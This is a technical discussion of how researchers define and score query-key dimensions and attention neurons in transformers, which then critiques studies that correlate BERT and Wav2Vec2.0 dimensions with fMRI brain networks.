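Papers use "attention neuron" for several objects. Some use it for a coordinate of the query or the key alone. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) uses it for a coordinate of z, the head's weighted mixture of values before multiplication by W_O. Others use it for a row or column of a weight matrix, such as the row of W_Q that holds the weights for one query coordinate (a column in papers that use row vectors). The weights do not change during a text, so researchers score such a neuron by setting its weights to zero and measuring the effect.

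| Unit | Values over a text | Own nonlinear function | Own output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key dimension | One per pair of tokens | No | No |
| Query or key coordinate alone | One per token | No | No |
| Coordinate of the value mixture z | One per token | No | Yes |
| Feed-forward neuron | One per token | Yes | Yes |

A coordinate of z has an output direction because W_O multiplies it by a fixed vector, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. Removing the coordinate therefore removes part of the head's output, while removing a query-key dimension only changes where the head attends.

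The effect of removing a neuron also depends on what replaces it. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a random half of the z coordinates in Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they fixed each replaced coordinate at its most common value, to 49.7% at its mean, and to 48.0% at zero. It fell to between 18% and 27% when they used values recorded on unrelated input.

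In BERT and GPT-2, which do not use RoPE, the choice of constant matters for queries but not for keys. Fixing coordinate i of every key at any constant has the same effect on attention as setting it to zero, because for a given query the remaining product is the same for every key and the softmax cancels it. Fixing coordinate i of every query leaves products that still vary from key to key, so the constant affects attention. In GPT-2's distance head, replacing the relevant query entries with their averages would change almost nothing, because the queries hardly differ. Setting those entries to zero would remove the fading.

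### Neurons selected by language

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, looked for neurons that a model needs for a particular language. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the feed-forward part of a layer. Let S be the table of unscaled scores and P_i the product matrix of dimension i. Their importance score for query neuron i is approximately

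‖softmax((S − P_i)/√d) − softmax(S/√d)‖

The importance of query neuron i is the change in the attention weights when query coordinate i is set to zero, which removes that dimension's products from the scores. Setting key coordinate i to zero removes the same products, so key neuron i gets the same importance. The method therefore counts a single query-key dimension as two neurons.

That equivalence does not hold with RoPE. The formula omits RoPE, but both tested models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, use it. They rotate the queries and keys after applying W_Q and W_K. At an offset where a pair of dimensions has rotated by 90 degrees, the first query coordinate multiplies the second key coordinate. Zeroing the first query coordinate and zeroing the first key coordinate therefore remove different products. In Mistral, zeroing a key coordinate also affects all four heads that share the key.

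Zhao and colleagues called a neuron language-specific if its importance exceeded a threshold on every document in a language. Zeroing these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, cut Vicuna's average summarization score across four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while zeroing the same number of random neurons gave a score of 26.7. The zeroed neurons included both attention and feed-forward neurons, so the result does not show what the query-key dimensions contributed.

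Another of their experiments separated the two kinds, using questions that test general knowledge. It zeroed the selected neurons in the middle layers only.

| Model | Selected neurons set to zero | Change in English accuracy (points) | Average change in other languages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Attention | −24.1 | −9.2 |
| Vicuna | Feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Mistral | Attention | −10.1 | −8.6 |
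| Mistral | Feed-forward | −0.1 | −2.4 |

The attention neurons mattered much more, but their effect was not specific to the language they were selected for, since performance in English fell most. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason in English in their middle layers. It could also result from the selection rule, which requires a neuron to be important in one language but doesn't require it to be unimportant in the others, so a neuron that the model needs for all text would be selected. The attention neurons also include value coordinates, which affect what a head writes.

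Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, improved the importance score by multiplying the change in attention weights by the value vectors. The score now ignores shifts of attention between tokens with the same value vector, which don't change the head's output. They studied 20 models in six languages, and separated neurons that mattered in all six from neurons they called exclusive to one. Removing either group sharply worsened the models' predictions of text, while removing random neurons barely affected them. But their formula for "exclusive" excludes only neurons that matter in all six languages, so a neuron that matters in five still counts as exclusive. Their ablations also combine attention and feed-forward neurons.

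Other studies ablate attention neurons separately, with mixed results. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that attention neurons selected for grammar were slightly more critical than feed-forward ones, although removing both together lowered accuracy by only about 3%. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking the 1,000 most important attention neurons made text prediction only mildly worse. These results are relevant to query-key dimensions only to the extent that the ablated neurons are query or key coordinates rather than value coordinates.

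### Why a query-key dimension is not like a feed-forward neuron

In Llama and similar models, feed-forward neuron k computes two weighted sums of the residual stream's entries, g_k and u_k, and combines them:

h_k = SiLU(g_k) · u_k,  where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, so 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03. The neuron can therefore be nearly off at most tokens and on at a few. At each token, it adds h_k times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so removing the neuron subtracts exactly that product from the layer's output.

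A query-key dimension has no such switch, since the softmax acts only on the sum over all dimensions. Suppose a head can see two tokens, and one dimension raises the first token's scaled score by 1 relative to the second. If the other dimensions score the two tokens equally, the first token's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If they already score the first token 7 higher, its weight rises only from 0.9991 to 0.9997. The dimension's product is the same in both cases, but in the second it has almost no effect on what the head does. By contrast, a feed-forward neuron with a given h_k adds the same vector to the residual stream regardless of the other neurons in its layer.

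## Measures of a single dimension's activity over a text

A query-key dimension has one product for every pair of tokens, so a text of 500 tokens gives 250,000 numbers per dimension. A researcher needs a formula to reduce these numbers to a single score, or to one value per stretch of text.

The 500 query entries and 500 key entries determine all 250,000 products in the product matrix. The common formulas summarise the query entries by one number and the key entries by another, then multiply the two. The choice of summary matters because, with some summaries, a dimension that determines all of a head's attention can get a score of zero.

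### The mean of the product matrix

Liu and colleagues, who defined the unit (layer, head, i) in BERT, measure its activity as the mean of the entries in its product matrix. In *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same measure to four models, including the image model ViT and the text model RoBERTa.

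Write q̄[i] for the average of dimension i's query entries over the n tokens of a text, and k̄[i] for the average of its key entries. The sum over queries and the sum over keys separate, so

(1/n²) Σ_a Σ_b q_a[i] k_b[i] = ((1/n) Σ_a q_a[i]) · ((1/n) Σ_b k_b[i]) = q̄[i] k̄[i]

The mean therefore keeps no information about which token matches which. Shuffling the key entries among the tokens could completely change the head's attention without changing the mean. The mean is also zero whenever the query entries or the key entries average to zero, however large the individual products are. Vig found coordinates in BERT's first layer whose sign marks which of two sentences a token belongs to. The mean for these coordinates would be near zero if the sentences were equally long and the entries were equal in magnitude.

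In the two-token example, dimension 1 has query and key entries of 2 at token A and −2 at token B. Its products are 4, −4, −4 and 4, so its mean is 0. Dimension 2 has query and key entries of 1 at both tokens, so its mean is 1. The mean therefore ranks dimension 2 above dimension 1, although dimension 1 determines all of the head's attention and removing dimension 2 changes no attention weight.

The same thing happens in general, as one can see by splitting each product into two terms:

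q_a[i] k_b[i] = q_a[i] k̄[i] + q_a[i] (k_b[i] − k̄[i])

The term q_a[i] k̄[i] is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The dimension affects attention only through the other term, which averages to zero over the keys. A mean over the whole product matrix therefore includes only the part that cannot affect attention. Ren and colleagues average the whole matrix for each input, so this applies to their ViT and RoBERTa scores.

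The mean product is arbitrary because it depends on BERT's key bias, which the softmax cancels. Adding 10 to the bias for dimension i would raise the mean product by 10 q̄[i] without changing anything BERT computes afterwards. Two copies of BERT that behave identically on every text can therefore differ in the measured activity of the same dimension.

The mean can still carry information about the text. W_Q and W_K act linearly, so apart from the biases, q̄[i] and k̄[i] are both weighted sums of the entries of the average input vector to the head. Their product may vary with the topic or style of a passage and may correlate with something outside the model, such as a brain recording. But it can be calculated from that average vector and the two rows of weights without comparing any two tokens, so it is better described as a feature of the layer's average input than as a measure of what the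 dimension does.

### The maximum, the minimum and the norm

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the mean may lose information and suggest trying the maximum or minimum of the product matrix. In these measures, positive and negative products don't cancel out. Dimension 1 has a maximum of 4 and a minimum of −4.

However, the largest and smallest products in the matrix are always an extreme query entry times an extreme key entry. One unusual token can therefore determine the score for a whole text, and a longer text is more likely to include one. The maximum and minimum also include the constants that the softmax removes, so both are 1 for dimension 2.

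The Frobenius norm uses every entry. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared products:

√(Σ_a Σ_b (q_a[i] k_b[i])²) = ‖q[i]‖ · ‖k[i]‖

Here ‖q[i]‖ is the length of the list of query entries, √(Σ_a q_a[i]²), and ‖k[i]‖ is the same for the keys. The identity on the right lets a program compute the norm from two sums of squares per dimension, without building the n-by-n table. *ThinK* (Xu, Jie and colleagues, 2024) uses the norm to choose which key coordinates a model can drop from memory. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) uses the identity to score single weights.

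The norm factorises just as the mean does, so it doesn't show which token matches which either. Its advantage is that products of opposite sign no longer cancel. Squaring it and dividing by the number of pairs gives

norm² / n² = (q̄[i]² + var q[i]) · (k̄[i]² + var k[i])

where var is the variance over the tokens. For dimension 1 this is (0 + 4)(0 + 4) = 16, and for dimension 2 it is (1 + 0)(1 + 0) = 1, so the norms are 8 and 2. The mean uses only the two averages, while the norm also includes how much the entries vary.

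The formula gives k̄[i]² the same weight as the variance of the keys, although only the variance can affect attention. Dimension 2 therefore has a norm of 2 even though it has no effect on attention. The norm also grows roughly in proportion to the text's length n, so comparing texts of different lengths requires dividing it by n first.

### Centring the keys

Subtracting k̄[i] from every key entry removes the part that the softmax would cancel anyway. The centred norm is

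‖q[i]‖ · √(Σ_b (k_b[i] − k̄[i])²)

After centring, the measure equals 8 for dimension 1, whose keys already average zero, and 0 for dimension 2, whose keys are all the same. These values now agree with what each dimension does. The mean is still not a useful measure after centring, because the mean of a centred product matrix is zero for every dimension and every text.

For a whole head, Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts each query's average attention score from that query's scores, and notes that the results still determine the attention weights. Summing the centred product matrices of all the dimensions and dividing by √d gives the same matrix of centred scores.

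The part that centring removes can be large. *SageAttention* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes each key in image and video generation models as a large bias shared by all tokens plus a small token-specific signal. Its method rounds queries and keys to 8-bit integers to speed up attention. In the video model CogVideoX, rounding each token's vectors cut a quality score from 3.768 to 1.924, but the score was 3.734 when the average key was subtracted before rounding. In a model like this, uncentred means and norms mostly describe the shared bias. The same may not be true of text models. In Llama, rounding did almost no harm with or without centring, so that test provides no evidence of a bias large enough to matter.

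With a causal mask, Lee distinguishes the average over the keys a token can see from the average over all keys in the text. Subtracting either one leaves attention unchanged, but the resulting norms differ. In the two-token example, token A can see only itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1 and no dimension can affect it. Centring on the visible keys correctly gives A's row a value of 0, and dimension 1 gets a norm of 5.66 from B's row alone. Centring on both keys would give A's row a value of 4 and raise the norm to 6.93. With the mask, the mean product also no longer equals the mean query value times the mean key value, because each query is paired with a different set of keys. Over the three visible pairs, dimension 1 has a mean product of 4/3 instead of 0.

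In models with RoPE, one has to centre the keys after the rotation, because an offset that all keys share before the rotation generally differs between positions after it.

Practical evidence for centring is weaker than the argument for it. Ilin and Richtárik combined it with causal masking and RoPE in eight variants of their score, and tested them on six models by deleting query and key weights. No variant consistently led to better performance in the pruned models. Centring is still the right choice for excluding products that cannot affect attention, but these tests give no reason to think it finds more important weights.

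A high centred norm can also come from an attention sink. Lee ran Llama-3.2-1B on 256 tokens of Dickens and found that, in one head, the first token's score averaged about 6.1 above the mean score for the same query, which gives it about 450 times the attention weight of a token with a mean score. Any dimension that helps create such a gap must have an unusual key entry at the first token, and this raises the dimension's centred norm even if the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

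### The size of the query coordinate

The simplest measure uses only the query entry, as |q_a[i]| at one token or ‖q[i]‖ over a text. The values at each token form a time course. In the example, ‖q[i]‖ is 2.83 for dimension 1 and 1.41 for dimension 2, so dimension 2 scores half as high as dimension 1 even though dimension 1 produces the whole effect and dimension 2 contributes nothing to it.

Leaving out the keys matters less for some purposes than for others. For the query of token a, the centred norm of its row in the product matrix is

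|q_a[i]| · √(Σ_b (k_b[i] − k̄[i])²)

Without a causal mask, the square root is the same for every query in the text, so the time courses of |q_a[i]| and the centred row norm have the same shape and the same correlation with any other series. With a mask, the square root changes as more keys become visible, so the match is only approximate.

Comparing dimensions requires looking at their keys as well as their query entries. Suppose one dimension has a query entry of 2 and keys that differ from their average by about 0.1, while another has a query entry of 0.5 and keys that differ by about 3. The first shifts scores by about 0.2 and the second by about 1.5, even though the second has the smaller query entry. Whang, Oh and colleagues (2026) state in *Dual-QK* that query size is a useful proxy when key coordinates have comparable scales, because otherwise a small query entry can multiply a large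 key entry.

The method reduces memory traffic by reading only the key coordinates where the current query is largest. To make this safe, it first remixes the coordinates in a way that preserves every score but evens out the sizes of the key coordinates. With 40% of the coordinates skipped, Qwen3-8B solved 90.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, but only 75.2% without the evening step. This fits the stated condition, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evening on skipping, because the method also rounds most key entries to 2 bits, and evened keys tolerate such rounding better.

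Using only the size of the key coordinate has the same problem in reverse. Xu and colleagues found that a few key coordinates in Llama models are large at nearly every token. If such a coordinate is also nearly constant, much of its size is the common part that centring removes.

### Removing the dimension

A more direct measure is how much the attention weights change when the dimension's products are subtracted from the scores, as in the importance score of Zhao and colleagues. In the example, removing dimension 1 changes each of the four attention weights by about 0.497, and the norm of the change is 0.99. Removing dimension 2 does not change them. Because this measure includes the softmax, it needs no separate centring step and works with a causal mask.

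One can also compare the weights before and after by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this after subtracting one component of a head's attention scores. For a single dimension and the query of token a, with w′ for the weights after removal, the divergence is

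D_a = Σ_b w_ab ln(w_ab / w′_ab)

This is 0.67 for dimension 1 at both tokens and 0 for dimension 2. When the products are small, D_a is about half the variance of q_a[i] k_b[i] / √d over the keys, with each key weighted by the attention it receives. The centred norm is built from the variance of the same quantity, but with all keys weighted equally. For a head that attends almost entirely to one token, the centred norm may therefore be high because of differences among keys that receive almost no attention, while D_a stays close to zero.

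Like Chen and colleagues, *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) multiplies the change in the attention weights by the value vectors, so the measure counts only changes in the head's output. For a single head, its formula gives query coordinate i and key coordinate i the same score. Yet the paper reports that the important neurons shared by vision-language models and text models trained for reasoning are overwhelmingly in the key matrices.

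Grouped-query attention may explain part of this, because removing a shared key coordinate affects every head in the group. Ilin and Richtárik account for this in their score, which sums the effect of deleting a key weight over every query head in the group. In a model with grouped-query attention, the number of important key neurons partly reflects how many heads share each key.

The main weakness of removal is that the result depends on the head's other dimensions. Suppose the head had a third dimension identical to dimension 1. Removing either copy would change each weight by only about 0.01, because the other copy would still separate the two keys. Both would look unimportant, although removing them together would give the two keys equal attention.

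Norms have a related problem, because the norms of separate dimensions do not determine the norm of their sum. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Adaptive Channel Elimination for KV Cache Compression*, derive the missing term. For two dimensions i and j with product matrices P_i and P_j,

‖P_i + P_j‖² = ‖P_i‖² + ‖P_j‖² + 2 (q[i] · q[j]) (k[i] · k[j])

where the dot products run over tokens. Two identical copies of dimension 1 give 64 + 64 + 128 = 256, so their joint norm is 16. If the second copy had its key entries reversed in sign, the last term would be −128 and the joint norm would be 0. Each dimension would still have a norm of 8, but together they would add nothing to any score. Tong and colleagues plotted these interaction terms for a real model and found that many were substantial.

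The table applies each measure to the two-token example without a causal mask.

| Measure | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean product | 0 | 1 | Everything that affects attention |
| Maximum and minimum product | 4 and −4 | 1 and 1 | All but the most extreme entries |
| Norm | 8 | 2 | Signs, and the fact that constants cancel |
| Query size | 2.83 | 1.41 | The keys |
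| Mean, keys centred | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Maximum, keys centred | 4 | 0 | All but the most extreme entries |
| Norm, keys centred | 8 | 0 | Signs, and the other dimensions |
| Change in attention weights on removal | 0.99 | 0 | The value vectors |
| Divergence on removal, per query | 0.67 | 0 | The value vectors |

Removal is the best of these measures for supporting a claim about what a dimension does to attention. The centred norm is a reasonable substitute when removal is too slow, and the uncentred norm is usable if the keys have little in common. The mean over a whole text is not useful for this purpose.

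### Windows and time courses

A time course has one value per moment, but the two tokens in a pair can belong to different moments. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only pairs within a short window. They were comparing BERT with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and their scanner recorded one image every 1.5 seconds while people listened to a story. For each 1.5-second interval, they built a small product matrix from the tokens of the words spoken in it and took the matrix's mean as the dimension's activity. They then smoothed the series with a standard curve for the delayed response of blood flow. The smoothing mixes neighbouring windows, so successive values are not independent.

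The windows are very short. One story, "Pie man", had 1,227 tokens and 282 brain images, or a little over four tokens per image. BERT can read at most 512 tokens at once, so it processed the story in segments of 505, 468 and 254 tokens. Each dimension has 538,565 products across these segments. If the tokens were spread evenly over the windows, only about 5,300 of the products, or about 1%, would fall within a window. Nearly a quarter of those 5,300 pair a token with itself.

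The discarded 99% include most of the pairs for which attention is useful. A pronoun and the name it refers to are often more than 1.5 seconds apart, as are many verbs and their subjects. If a dimension helps a head link such words, the windowed score leaves out the products that link them. The score still indirectly reflects some long-range information, because earlier layers have already mixed the context into the vectors from which the head computes its queries and keys.

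The short windows do have one benefit. Within window j, the mean is the product of the window's own averages, q̄_j[i] k̄_j[i]. With k̄[i] as the average over the whole segment, this splits into

q̄_j[i] k̄[i] + q̄_j[i] (k̄_j[i] − k̄[i])

The softmax still cancels the effect of q̄_j[i] k̄[i], but the other term can affect attention. That term is positive when the dimension gives the window's tokens higher scores with one another than with the segment as a whole. So the windowed mean, unlike the mean over the whole segment, contains some information about attention. If all keys share a large bias, however, q̄_j[i] k̄[i] dominates, and the time course mostly follows the window's average query entry.

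An alternative is to window only the queries. For each token, one computes the centred row norm or the divergence D_a over every key the token can attend to, then averages these values over the tokens in the window. This includes distant query-key pairs and assigns each pair to the time of its query. In BERT, however, a token can also attend to words that the listener has not yet heard, which a causal mask would prevent. Liu and colleagues list BERT's two-way attention as a limitation of their comparison.

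Ren and colleagues divided films into one-second steps and gave the models the first frame of each step and a text description. Each step is a separate input, so the product matrix covers the whole input and there are no distant pairs to discard. However, the models have no access to what happened earlier in the film.

Feed-forward neurons have one value per token, so measuring their activity doesn't require combining values from pairs of tokens. *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024) averages the outputs of BERT's feed-forward layers over the tokens in each fMRI interval. This gives 9,216 units, the same as the number of query-key dimensions, because each layer has 768 feed-forward outputs and 12 heads of 64 dimensions. The two sets contain different units, so a result about one set of 9,216 "artificial neurons" doesn't apply to the other.

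### Stability from one passage to the next

A dimension's score on one passage describes the dimension in general only if it would score similarly on other passages. Xu and colleagues rely on this kind of stability. They compute each norm from the last few queries of the prompt because they argue that attention there resembles attention during the generated answer. They then drop the key coordinates with the lowest scores.

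Tong and colleagues question the assumption that later queries resemble those in the prompt. They found that query coordinates fluctuate considerably while a model generates text, and that coordinates with a larger average size vary more. As a precaution, their method never drops the coordinates with the largest norms, even if their scores from the prompt are low.

This finding gives more reason for caution about the level of a score than about the ranking of dimensions. Doubling every entry of a coordinate doubles both its average size and its standard deviation, so coordinates on a larger scale would vary more even if they differed in no other way. A large coordinate could fluctuate a great deal and still be larger than the others at every token.

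Other work suggests that the ranking changes too. Whang and colleagues report that the importance of a coordinate changes with each query, and they choose the coordinates again for each generated token. In models that read images, *Rotation-Aligned Key Channel Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language Model Inference* (2026) found that the unimportant key coordinates differ between image tokens. A dimension with a moderate score over a whole text may therefore be moderately active throughout, or very active at a few tokens and inactive at the rest. The row norm or D_a at each token can distinguish these cases, and computing the ranking separately on two halves of the text shows whether it depends on the passage.

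## Matching dimensions and heads to brain recordings

Liu and colleagues built their windowed time courses to test whether the activity of single BERT dimensions rises and falls with activity in the human brain. A good match would give evidence from outside the model about what a dimension does. For example, a dimension that followed the brain's language areas through a whole story might be doing something linguistic. The researchers found a match for nearly all 9,216 dimensions, but the way they chose the matches could produce fairly high correlations by itself.

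### Two stories and 128 brain networks

The recordings come from Narratives, a public collection of fMRI scans of people listening to stories. Liu and colleagues used scans of 75 listeners for "Pie man", about a journalist who reports on a man with supernatural abilities, and 59 for "Shapes", about a boy who dreams of a monster. Each story lasts about seven minutes, which gives 282 brain images for "Pie man" and 270 for "Shapes".

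An fMRI image consists of tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Liu and colleagues reduced these to 128 functional brain networks, which are sets of voxels whose signals fluctuate together. To find them, they trained a small neural network with 128 units in its last layer on the images from both stories. Each unit's response, averaged over listeners, is the time course of one brain network. The two stories share the same 128 spatial maps, so "network 57" means the same brain regions in both.

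Liu and colleagues correlated the smoothed time course of every dimension with that of every network, which gave about 1.18 million correlations per story. They then paired each dimension with its most strongly correlated network, and each network with its most strongly correlated dimension.

| Result | "Pie man" | "Shapes" |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions whose best correlation is significant | 9,176 (99.57%) | 9,097 (98.71%) |
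| Networks' best correlation with any dimension, on average | 0.436 | 0.442 |

The dimensions' best correlations with brain networks rose roughly linearly with layer depth, and the dimension that best matched a given network was most often in layers 10 to 12. The most strongly correlated pair in "Pie man" was L8H2D51 and network 126. This network combines language areas with the default mode network, a set of regions that neuroscientists associate with integrating information over long stretches of a story.

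The network most often paired with dimensions differed between the two stories. In "Pie man" it was network 89, which includes Broca's area, a classic language region. In "Shapes" it was network 57, which covers regions for working memory and the default mode network. Liu and colleagues attribute the change to differences in the language of the stories, but it could also mean that the pairings are unstable. Because the maps are shared, one could test this by pairing dimensions with networks in "Pie man" and then measuring the same pairs in "Shapes".

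### Part-of-speech labels

To find out what a dimension responds to, Liu and colleagues took its 500 query-key pairs with the largest products in each of a story's three segments, or 1,500 pairs per story. They tagged the query and key in each pair using 17 tags (15 parts of speech and two for BERT's special markers), which allow 289 combinations. The most common combination became the dimension's label.

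The most common label for a dimension can apply to only a small share of its pairs. For L1H8D59, that label was noun–noun, which covered 13.53% of the 1,500 pairs, or about 203. Whether this share is unusual depends on how many of the text's tokens were nouns. If 20% were nouns, about 4% of randomly chosen pairs would be noun–noun, and the dimension would clearly favour nouns. Chance alone would explain the figure if 37% were nouns.

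The 500 pairs from a segment also amount to far fewer than 500 separate observations, because the largest products come from a few tokens with extreme entries. Just 23 tokens with large query entries and 22 with large key entries are enough to form 506 pairs. A name that the story repeats often could supply many of those tokens.

The labels can also come from pairs of tokens anywhere in a segment, whereas the time courses include only pairs within one window. The pairs that gave L1H8D59 its "noun–noun" label may therefore have contributed little to the signal that matched the brain recordings.

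For L8H2D51, nouns made up 30.20% of the queries and pronouns 23.07% of the keys. Liu and colleagues suggest that working out what a pronoun refers to may recruit the default mode network. But attention moves information from the key's token to the query's token. To work out who "he" is, a head would need a query at "he" that matches the key of a name, whereas here the nouns are the queries and the pronouns are the keys.

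The same dimensions received different labels in the two stories. More of them were labeled determiner–noun or verb–noun in "Pie man", and more were labeled pronoun–pronoun or punctuation–punctuation in "Shapes". BERT's weights were identical for both stories, so the labels depend partly on the story.

### Choosing the best of many smooth signals

If a dimension is unrelated to all 128 networks, its correlation with any one of them would typically be about 0.06 in either direction, given 282 independent time points. But fMRI images are not independent, because blood flow takes several seconds to rise and fall. If both series are random noise smoothed by the standard blood-flow curve, 282 images provide about as much evidence as 80 independent ones, and the typical chance correlation grows to about 0.11.

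Choosing the maximum then raises it much further. The largest of 128 independent correlations of this kind averages about 0.29, and the largest of 9,216 averages about 0.41. The second average is not far below the 0.436 and 0.442 that Liu and colleagues report for the networks' best dimensions.

These figures are rough. The networks overlap and the dimensions resemble one another, so there are fewer independent chances of a high correlation than the counts suggest, which lowers the chance level. Real recordings drift more slowly than smoothed noise, which raises it. Still, a correlation of 0.44 means little unless we know how strongly unrelated signals would correlate after the same selection.

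The significance test meant to address this used 5,000 randomisations, but Liu and colleagues do not say what they randomised. If they shuffled the time points, the shuffled signals lost their smoothness, and the test compared smooth signals with jagged ones. Phase randomisation would keep the smoothness. The test would also have to repeat the selection of the best of the 128 networks in every random run, since the real result includes that selection.

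Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study needs a strong baseline, such as recordings of people listening to shuffled stories. Besides the limits of two-way attention and of the mean product, they note that further training could change BERT's parameters. They also note that their interpretations cover few pairs and rely only on part of speech.

Because the mean product also depends on BERT's key bias, two copies of BERT that behave identically could match different brain networks.

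### A speech model and a cross-story control

A second study from the same laboratory had a better baseline. *Fine-grained Artificial Neurons in Audio-transformers for Disentangling Neural Auditory Encoding* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Wav2Vec2.0, a transformer that processes recorded speech. Its base version also has 9,216 query-key dimensions. Each token covers 25 milliseconds of sound and overlaps the next by 5 milliseconds, so a 1.5-second window holds 75 tokens and 5,625 pairs of tokens, compared with about 19 pairs in a BERT window.

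Zhou and colleagues used "Pie man" and a story called "The Man Who Forgot Ray Bradbury", cut to the same number of brain images. When the model and the listeners heard the same story, the dimensions' best correlations averaged 0.331 for "Pie man" and 0.314 for the other story. When the researchers compared the model's response to one story with the brain's response to the other, the averages fell to 0.191 for one pairing and 0.210 for the other.

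Nothing in one story can explain the timing of the brain's response to an unrelated one, so the value of about 0.2 estimates what smooth signals and choosing the best network produce without any shared content. This is lower than the 0.29 calculated above and about what 16 independent networks would produce, which suggests that the 128 networks overlap a great deal.

Zhou and colleagues report significant correlations for more than 99.7% of dimensions in both stories. With 282 independent time points, a single correlation above about 0.14 would reach p < 0.01 in a one-sided test. A typical cross-story match would therefore also pass a test that ignored both smoothness and selection.

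The drop from above 0.3 to about 0.2 is good evidence that the dimensions share something with the brain that is specific to the story. But swapping stories changes loudness, pauses, speech rate and meaning all at once, so a dimension that only followed the loudness of the voice would pass this control. The most popular network in both stories includes Heschl's gyrus, where the cortex first processes sound, and most of the dimensions paired with it are in layers 1 to 4. Both findings fit a fairly simple response to sound.

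The control also covers only each dimension's best match among the networks. In the other direction, each network's best match among the 9,216 dimensions averaged 0.426 and 0.420. These matches were chosen from far more candidates, so 0.2 is not the right baseline for them.

Zhou and colleagues labelled dimensions by phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words. They took the 1,500 largest products in each of 25 audio segments and counted the phoneme pairs in a 38-by-38 table. The table was quite even when averaged over the dimensions paired with the most frequently matched network, so these dimensions had no common preference. Some individual dimensions preferred certain pairs, such as vowels with vowels. The examples they show are the same dimensions in both stories, matched with similar networks.

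That repetition makes the phoneme labels more convincing than the part-of-speech labels. They still need a baseline, because long sounds contain more tokens. A vowel lasting 100 milliseconds covers about five tokens, which form 25 vowel–vowel pairs. These are also selected examples, and Zhou and colleagues say that other results, including some tied to particular layers, reproduced less well.

### What an untrained model would add

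Whereas the cross-story control keeps the trained model and changes the story, an untrained-model control runs the same story through a copy of the model with random weights, so any correlation that remains cannot come from what the model learned.

In BERT, speech rate alone could produce such correlations. The number of tokens per window varies, and each token also forms a pair with itself. In a window of m tokens, these self-pairs make up a share 1/m of all pairs. If the tokens' entries vary independently of one another, the expected mean product is

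μ_q μ_k + c/m

where μ_q and μ_k are the dimension's average query and key entries and c is the covariance between a token's own query and key entries. With c = 1 and both averages at zero, a window with two tokens has an expected activity of 0.5, and a window with eight tokens 0.125. The dimension would seem to become less active whenever the speaker talked faster.

This can happen even with random weights, because a token's query and key entries both come from the same vector, so they usually covary. If a brain network also follows speech rate, an untrained dimension can correlate with it (a negative correlation becomes positive if c is negative). In Wav2Vec2.0, every window has 75 tokens, so speech rate cannot have this effect through the number of tokens, though the audio still contains plenty of information about speech rate.

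Studies of whole layers show that untrained models can predict brain activity well. Hadidi, Feghhi and Song (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that confounds, particularly position and word rate, fully account for untrained models' scores in three widely used datasets. However, *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that trained versions of three kinds of language model, including GPT-2 and BERT, scored consistently higher than untrained versions.

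Neither study of single dimensions includes an untrained model. If untrained BERT also reached correlations near 0.44, the original result would reflect the story's timing and the selection of the best match. If it scored much lower, the difference would show how much training contributed, but not which part of BERT's learned computation matched the brain.

### Predicting brain activity from head outputs

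Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) compared whole heads with brain recordings in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, using a method that avoids several of these problems. They recorded z, each head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors before W_O. BERT-base's heads produce 9,216 of these value coordinates per token, which are distinct from the model's query-key dimensions, although there are also 9,216 of those.

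For each 1.5-second brain image, Kumar and colleagues gave BERT the words spoken during the image and in the 30 seconds before it. They then averaged z over the words spoken during the image. A head could therefore use distant context but not words from later images, which the listener had not yet heard.

Kumar and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts activity in each of 1,000 brain areas from all the heads together, rather than searching for a best-matching signal. They divided each story into three continuous stretches, fitted the regression on two and tested its predictions on the third. The regression also included the number of words and phonemes in each brain image, which phonemes occurred, and whether there was silence. They left these variables out when making the test predictions, which limits how much of the heads' measured accuracy can come from tracking speech rate.

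In brain recordings from 63 people listening to three stories, the outputs of BERT's attention heads predicted brain activity about as well as its full layer outputs. Head outputs also predicted activity better than parts of speech and grammatical relations did in nine of ten regions involved in language. The head outputs that best predicted a brain area came, on average, from layer 7.2, and the best full layer outputs came from layer 8.9.

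Kumar and colleagues also tested a single number per head, the length of the averaged z. In the temporal areas at the side of the brain, these lengths predicted activity better than GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. GloVe did better in the angular gyrus, a region linked to meaning. But the lengths correlated at about 0.8 with word rate and phoneme rate. Part of this correlation probably comes from silence, because images without words were given a value of zero. A correlation between a head's length and a brain signal would therefore be hard to interpret without the extra variables in the regression.

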